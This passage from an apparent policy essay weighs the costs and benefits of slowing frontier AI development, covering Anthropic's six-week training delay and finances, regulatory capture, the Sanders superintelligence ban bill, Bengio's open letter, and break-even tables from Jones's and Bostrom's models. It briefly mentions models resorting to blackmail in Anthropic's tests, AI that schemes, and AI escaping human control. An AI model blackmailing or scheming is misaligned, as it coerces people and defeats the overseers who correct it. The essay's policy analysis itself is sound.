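So far, the market has reacted the other way. The shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened on 30 November, after the announcement of the delay. They had fallen below the offering price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Investors may also have concluded, as the AI Futures Project did, that six weeks would change very little.

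Anthropic can easily afford a short delay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If a new model would raise that by 10%, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $800 million. Mowshowitz estimates that the company had $131 billion on hand in October. The share offering and a private placement, which NPR puts at $26 billion, added more than $100 billion to that. This supports Amodei's claim that the listing strengthened the company's resolve, or at least its ability to act on it.

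The longer run looks harder. Fortune reported that the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a filing on 2 November. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The payments fall due over a long period and revenue is growing fast, but Anthropic made the commitments assuming that growth would continue. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A delay of a year, the kind Amodei thinks would make a large difference to safety, could leave Anthropic paying for computers it wasn't fully using while customers moved to rivals.

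Mowshowitz found a more direct conflict in the prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In September, Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". A company can be careful about something it needs to survive, but it will be very tempted to decide that it has been careful enough.

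Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He was slightly too pessimistic, since Anthropic's November measures included delaying a training run without waiting for other companies. But the measures were small enough that his larger point still holds.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the prospectus's warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and mentions the Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation among the other risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and thinks AI companies should have to publish a second document for the public. The complaint is fair,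 although securities law requires only the document for investors. The warnings may even make delay a bit easier, because people who bought shares in a company that had described its duty to humanity on the front page can hardly claim to be surprised by a safety delay.

### Political pressure and the charge of regulatory capture

Political pressure can favor looser or tighter restrictions on AI. The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in February was about loosening the limits on how its customers use Claude. In June, according to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Amodei's promise not to bend seems to concern pressure to loosen restrictions. He can't object to government restrictions in general, since the law he proposes would let officials block a model before its training begins.

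The refusal in February is decent evidence that Amodei will accept losses to keep a commitment, but that dispute wasn't about speed. It would be harder for him to refuse if the government asked Anthropic to train faster because China was catching up, since he himself argues that democracies must stay ahead.

In Washington the main charge against Amodei's plan is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. According to Axios, David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, applied the phrase to the November proposals. Yann LeCun had made the same accusation a year earlier over Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers.

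The economic logic behind the charge is sound. Suppose audits and evaluators cost a company $100 million a year. That would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would have to close. Rules can therefore protect large companies from competition even when they seem to burden every company.

How well this fits Amodei's law depends on whom the law covers. He aims it at frontier models, which only a handful of very rich companies can train. The waiting period would bind whoever is ahead, so a company building a weaker model could catch up. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, which a company looking for convenient regulation would be unlikely to want. But if all the leading companies had to wait equally long, their order would tend to stay the same, and Anthropic is near the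 top. A small company that reached the frontier would also face the full burden of the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

Capture is thus a good reason to look closely at where the thresholds lie, but it doesn't show whether the dangers are real, because a rule can help the company that proposes it and still be needed. Legislators will probably have to deal with both possibilities soon. Democrats won a majority in the House in November, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority.

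### Warnings as marketing

Another objection is that the warnings help to sell the product. Someone who says his technology could take over the internet is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Quartz wrote that the January essay read partly like "a positioning statement". A familiar criticism, according to saanyaojha, is that Amodei must be frightening the public to protect his market position or slow competitors. But saanyaojha rejects this and sees someone who feels a genuine obligation to describe what is coming.

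Sincerity is hard to judge from an essay, and even a sincere warning can be good for business. In both of his essays on pacing, Amodei responds by pointing to what Anthropic has given up. He wrote in September that it had tried to put "prudence over profit" even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. In November he added that it had often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead. The lost government business, the paused releases and biologists' inability to use its best public model are real examples. The training delay is a weaker example if it raised the share price, because investors then rewarded Anthropic for its caution.

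Amodei's own account of the race to the top partly supports the objection. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In his account, a reputation for safety is supposed to attract people and money because that leads rivals to copy the practices behind it. The danger is that a reputation attracts people whether or not those practices are any good, and that rivals can copy the reputation more easily than the practices. This is another reason to want evaluators whose reports Anthropic can't veto.

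Karpf thinks Amodei's concern and self-interest are both real and can't be reconciled, so nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. His example is that Amodei was very worried in September, but not enough to delay the share sale. Amodei could answer that the sale paid for the caution. He could also point out that he is asking for a law that would partly take the decision away from him, which is roughly what Karpf wants.

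## How the dangers are weighed against the cures

Lawmakers who regulate the pace of AI development need some view of how valuable delay is. Slowing AI down may let people die of diseases it could have cured, while hurrying may raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills far more. Amodei argues for a position between the two but gives no numbers.

### The argument for a middle way

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI either "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic has therefore "sought a middle way". In November he added that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Put together, the argument is:

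1. If nobody builds powerful AI, the world loses its benefits, including cures. If only some countries hold back, authoritarian states may build it first.
2. Building it too fast is reckless.
3. Building it carefully can make the danger very small.
4. So companies should build it, at a pace that leaves time for care.

On 13 September, CBS asked Amodei about a bill to ban superintelligence. In the Chinese transcript by 龙, he says a complete ban is wrong because people would never get the medical breakthroughs, an outcome he can't accept. He adds that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would develop the technology anyway.

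These two losses can't both occur in full. If the United States stopped and China carried on, the main loss would be the military and political one that Amodei fears. Cures could still be discovered in China, and their makers would probably want to sell them abroad. If a ban worked everywhere, the world would lose the cures, but no dictatorship would get ahead.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that companies will be careful. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", meaning that AI turns out well if everyone does their job. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he also objects to Amodei presenting himself as the reasonable middle between two extremes. Being in the middle is no evidence for a position, so Amodei's argument depends on the claim that careful building works.

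### Estimates of the risk

In November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the chance depends on what developers do. When CBS asked how likely AI was to kill everyone, he gave no figure but said the probability would be very low if people built the technology the right way and very high if they built it the wrong way.

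Amodei had given odds before. On a podcast in 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25%, and in September 2025 he told a conference there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Both estimates cover more than extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so his worry is about later ones.

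Outsiders can estimate a risk that depends on companies' choices by estimating how likely each choice is. If there is an 80% chance that the industry is careful, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it is careless, with a 40% risk, the overall risk is 8.8%. People deciding whether to allow the technology need such an estimate, even though Amodei is right that better choices would lower the risk.

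### What a year of delay costs

Suppose AI's cures would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths worldwide. A one-year delay would then result in 20 million more deaths, equal to 0.24% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. The delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.24 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.76%.

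This calculation assumes that the cures arrive exactly a year later, that every death counts equally, that only people alive now matter, and that the delay has no other effects. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Assumption | Cost of a one-year delay | Loss in the catastrophe | Fall in risk needed to break even, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
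| Basic case | 20 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.24 |
| Slow trials mean that a year's delay in AI delays cures by only three months | 5 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.06 |
| Life-years count, with 10 gained per averted death and 40 lost per person in an extinction | 200 million years | 328 billion years | 0.06 |
| Extinction also prevents 100 billion future lives | 20 million lives | 108.2 billion lives | 0.02 |
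| AI would avert all 62 million deaths a year | 62 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.76 |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 20 million lives | 820 million lives | 2.4 |
| The catastrophe kills 5 million people | 20 million lives | 5 million lives | Impossible |

A one-year delay loses one year of cures, whether they would start next year or in ten years. The start date therefore matters little unless people give less weight to distant benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, cures ten years away count for about 26% less, which lowers the break-even point to 0.18.

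The life-years row reflects that cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's mostly kill older people, who might die of something else within a decade. Including future generations affects the comparison more. Someone who cares about future people as much as people alive today should accept a year's delay for a very small gain in safety, even if they expect only 100 billion more people to be born.

The last row applies to the biological attack Amodei describes, which could kill millions. Delaying all medical progress for a year would lead to more deaths than it would prevent, even if the delay were certain to stop such an attack. Safeguards aimed at dangerous biology are a much better answer, provided they don't delay most of the useful work.

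Job losses and dictatorship don't fit the table, because most of their victims survive. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction should include it in the calculation, but it could count for or against delay. Delay gives democracies time to write limits into law, but also lets authoritarian rivals catch up.

If Hubinger's figure of 10% is roughly right, a year of delay has to remove only about a fortieth of the risk to break even in the basic case. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk, so by his own account a year's delay is easily worth it. If Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones cures by the same 2 to 3 days that forecasters estimate for dangerous capabilities, lowering the risk by less than 0.002 percentage points would be enough to break even.

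### Growth and longer lives in Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones describes his risk figures as completely made up.

The rule for stopping compares a year's growth with the value of the lives at risk. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should keep running the AI while *δ* × *v* is smaller than *g*. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1% and growth is 10%, *δ* × *v* is about 6%, which is less than *g*, so the AI should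 run.

But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How fast *v* rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
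| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are, which is why a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in the model. The result is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, the cost starts at 12%, and the best choice in the model is never to turn the AI on, for any of the three values of *γ*.

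If *γ* is 2, well-being has a ceiling. Jones's formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so well-being is 6 today and would rise only to 7 with infinite wealth. A one-off gamble for infinite wealth is then worth taking only if the risk of extinction is below one in seven, or about 14%, since a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6.

The value of longer life has no such ceiling. Jones says its benefits are "in the same units" as extinction, since both can be measured in years of life. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and changed nothing else, a one-time gamble would break even at a 50% risk of extinction, assuming that years in the distant future count as much as years now. In Jones's fuller model, doubling lifespans can justify a double-digit risk even for cautious people.

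These results support Amodei's emphasis on medicine. If AI could only make rich people richer, most people in rich countries would have good reason to refuse even a fairly small risk of extinction. Cures are a much stronger reason to accept some danger, although most of those Amodei forecasts would extend life by years rather than double it.

The model is less useful for deciding how fast to go, because it assumes a fixed yearly risk. Amodei rejects this view of the risk as a roll of cosmic dice. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that extends the model, also calls it "a big if" that society could decide about AI collectively. Competing companies and countries each get the benefits of their own speed but share the risk with everyone else.

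Society could also spend money on safety instead of slowing AI development. The usual estimates value an American's life at $10 million, which implies that an American should be willing to pay about $100,000, or two and a half years of average consumption, to avoid a 1% risk of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In some of its scenarios, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks of extinction. Spending that much would make sense whether or not companies also slowed down.

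### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Because everyone alive will die eventually, he concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He considers only the interests of people who exist now.

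In Bostrom's simplest model, launching a superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The model assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, so the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400. Bostrom means this as a statement about life expectancy and doesn't claim that such a risk is acceptable. At 96%, the average would be higher, but everyone would almost certainly die. His more complicated models allow for this kind of objection, for instance by giving less weight to each additional year of life.

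Bostrom's 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. The threshold for waiting one year is far lower. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, 62 million people would die during a year's wait, so the wait would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. A person could therefore accept the 97% figure and still want to wait for years, as long as each year made the launch safer by more than that amount.

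How long to wait depends on how quickly safety improves. Suppose the risk is 10% today and the basic threshold of 0.24 points a year applies:

| Effect of each extra year on the remaining risk | Years worth waiting | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by half | 5 | 0.3% |
| Cuts it by a tenth | 14 | 2.3% |
| Cuts it by a fiftieth | 0 | 10% |

Fairly slow progress in reducing the risk justifies a longer wait than fast progress, because a lot of risk still remains. Very slow progress justifies no wait at all, because each year of waiting saves fewer lives than it loses. But if 100 billion future lives also count, waiting more than a century becomes worthwhile even when progress is very slow.

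Bostrom's advice for many situations is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a very capable system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. A pause at that point may be more useful than an earlier one because researchers can study the system they are worried about. Amodei gives much the same reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023, calling today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. The two differ mainly over how close developers are to a very capable system, and a developer that misjudged this could build one before it had begun to slow down.

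In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the perspective of minimising extinction risk for its own sake, which would take future generations into account. This deliberate omission is the biggest gap in his analysis. In a reply to a reader of that version, he says he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered. He ended his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal perspective. So the paper is good evidence that people alive today have a large stake in AI's success, but not a recommendation to hurry.

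### The case for going faster

A person who wants no slowdown at all has to believe that a year of extra safety work would lower the risk by less than the threshold. They might believe this because they think the total risk is tiny. If the total risk is 0.1%, removing all of it wouldn't justify a year's delay in the basic case.

That belief is hard to reconcile with a forecast of cures within a decade. Jones points out that the benefits and dangers are correlated, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Someone who expects AI to remain a modest tool can consistently dismiss the danger, but should then expect modest medical progress too, so a delay would do less harm.

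A better argument for speed is that companies or governments would waste the time gained by slowing down. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and if only the careful companies stopped for a year, others might get ahead of them. Amodei's embedded evaluators partly address this worry, because they could report whether a company is using the time for safety.

In January, Amodei was closer to this camp. He favoured limited rules at first and wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before governments did much more. That is a sensible way to avoid bad regulation, but a government that waited for proof might refuse worthwhile delays, because no test can show whether a year of work has lowered the chance of extinction by 0.24 points. By September, he thought the evidence was strong enough to slow down.

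Häggström objects that Bostrom and Amodei would both still go too fast. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls a paper by Bostrom and one by Amodei arguments for "AI accelerationism", which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits neither man very well, since Bostrom recommends a pause before deployment and Amodei now recommends slowing development. But Häggström's criticism applies to anyone who wants to approach a dangerous threshold without a reliable way to stop there.

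### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, ten days after Amodei rejected a ban on CBS. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

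According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also ban systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

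Powerful AI as Amodei defines it falls under the ban, because it would outperform leading experts in most fields. Some existing models might too, because the threshold includes systems that only match human performance, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might count as artificial general intelligence. The ban's reach would depend largely on how the agency interpreted "broad range". That interpretation would have large consequences, because the bill instructs the agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligence.

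Amodei's reply that people would never get the medical breakthroughs is too strong, because biologists would go on working and a ban would mostly restore the old pace. If a century of discoveries came steadily over 100 years instead of 10, the average discovery would arrive 45 years later. At 20 million deaths a year, that delay would mean about 900 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, a ban would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 11 percentage points.

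Eleven points is close to Hubinger's lower bound and less than half of Amodei's 25%. If all of that 25% were extinction risk and a ban could remove it, the ban would prevent more deaths than it caused, even if future generations were given no weight. Amodei can resist this conclusion only by arguing that careful building would remove most of the risk with less loss of life, or that a ban wouldn't work.

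He has a good case that a ban would be hard to enforce, since it would have to cover every country able to build such systems, for as long as anyone knew how. Sanders and Casar would make an international ban American policy and pursue it through agreements and export controls. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that the danger makes cooperation necessary, because a race for such a technology would be suicidally reckless. The danger does give countries a reason to cooperate, but they would still need a way to check one another. Amodei's proposal for global coordination has the same problem, though a broken agreement to go slowly might do less damage than a broken ban, because the countries that kept the agreement would still have recent AI of their own.

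The bill has little chance of passing soon. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Its requirement for federal approval before deployment may be more achievable than the rest. That requirement resembles the power to block models in Amodei's November plan.

### Bengio's call to leave the frontier companies

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, doubts that the companies can build it carefully. In his open letter of 8 October, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he tells their safety-minded staff to leave. He thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that America must get ahead of China, because he thinks neither country is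 prepared to build AI safely.

Two weeks earlier, Bengio had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). This directly challenges the claim that careful building can make the danger very small. Anthropic can point to progress, such as models that no longer resort to blackmail in its tests, but new failures have appeared since. Nobody has shown that current methods would control an AI much more capable than people, so Amodei's confidence rests on a prediction about future research.

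Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This is too strict as a rule for decisions, because every option carries some risk. A world without advanced AI could still suffer a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Amodei accepts that people can never reduce risks to zero. Bengio's statement is more persuasive as a rule about companies, which shouldn't gamble with other people's lives for profit, however good they think the odds are.

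Whether staff should leave a company depends on what they would do there and what they would do outside it. If the company replaced a safety researcher with someone less worried and kept building at the same speed, the departure could make its models more dangerous. If many left at once, the company might have to slow down. Bengio concedes that insiders have more information and resources than the public, which gives them some influence.

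People who leave an AI company can keep working on safety, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which now has evaluators inside Anthropic. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. He thinks luck partly explains why Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can say such things publicly more easily than employees can, but companies still need people who know how to fix the problems evaluators find.

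Bengio's own alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that doesn't scheme and respects human safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, which is a lot for a research group, but Anthropic takes in that much revenue in little more than a day. Even if LawZero's approach works, frontier companies will have to adopt it, or governments will have to make them.

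### Cures from narrower tools

People can choose which kinds of AI to build, but in his argument Amodei considers only whether to build it and how fast. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes but can't browse the internet, run a company's accounts or copy itself to another computer. A similar program for designing drugs could help medicine with almost no danger of escaping human control, and it would replace few office workers.

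If narrow tools could avert half of the 20 million deaths, more general AI would avert only the other half. Delaying general AI by a year would then mean 10 million more deaths, and the break-even point would fall to 0.12 points. The threshold for a permanent ban would fall from 11 points to 5.5. The Sanders and Casar bill seems to allow narrow tools, since a program that only designs molecules doesn't match people across a broad range of domains, although the temporary pause might cover some advanced tools.

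Trials of AI-discovered drugs so far suggest that narrow tools are better at designing molecules than at working out what causes a disease. Explaining Alzheimer's may require connecting findings from many fields and choosing the next experiment. Nobody has yet shown that general models are much better at this than narrow tools, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

Allowing only narrow tools would also leave most of the danger from misuse. A program that designs painkillers from venom can design toxins, and it doesn't need general intelligence to do it. A law that banned all broader systems would still have to control access to the most dangerous biological tools.

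Commercial incentives are the harder problem, because companies would have strong reasons to build general AI even if narrow tools could deliver every cure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions that Anthropic boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion, while the world spends less than $2 trillion a year on medicines. Cures are therefore only a small part of what investors in general AI hope to sell, even though they may be the best moral argument for building it.

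### Who may accept the risk for everyone

A single decision to build superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would rather live out their present lives, whereas the patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can refuse the operation. Häggström, who is 58, writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström survives to 65.

People also have good reasons to disagree about how fast AI should advance. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old about 0.1%. If AI would save them both, and each cared only about surviving, the 80-year-old should accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least about 5 percentage points, while a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points would be enough for the 20-year-old.

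The result also depends on income. In Jones's model with *γ* at 2, the average American values a year of life at 6 years of their own consumption. Someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5 years, and someone who consumes twice as much values it at 13. At a yearly risk of 2%, the poorest of the three gains from running the AI and the other two lose. At 1%, the average person gains as well, but the richest still loses. This assumes that growth reaches all three equally, which the poorest has the most reason to doubt.

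No single speed could suit all these people, so somebody has to decide for others. Amodei says it shouldn't be him. He is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders making these decisions, Rogelberg reports, and he wrote in his September essay that society "must have a say". Karpf replies that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Anthropic is still training models while it asks for a law, so it is already imposing some risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

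A ban would also impose a decision on people who hadn't agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk. But extinction, unlike a ban, can't be reversed. This is a reason to require broader agreement before risking extinction, though it is little comfort to someone who would die during the delay.

Societies often let governments accept dangers on everyone's behalf, as they do with nuclear power stations. A vote in Congress would give a decision about AI more legitimacy than a vote of Anthropic's board, but Congress represents only about 4% of the people at risk. An international agreement could cover nearly everyone, but some of the signatories would be dictatorships, whose citizens would have had no say.
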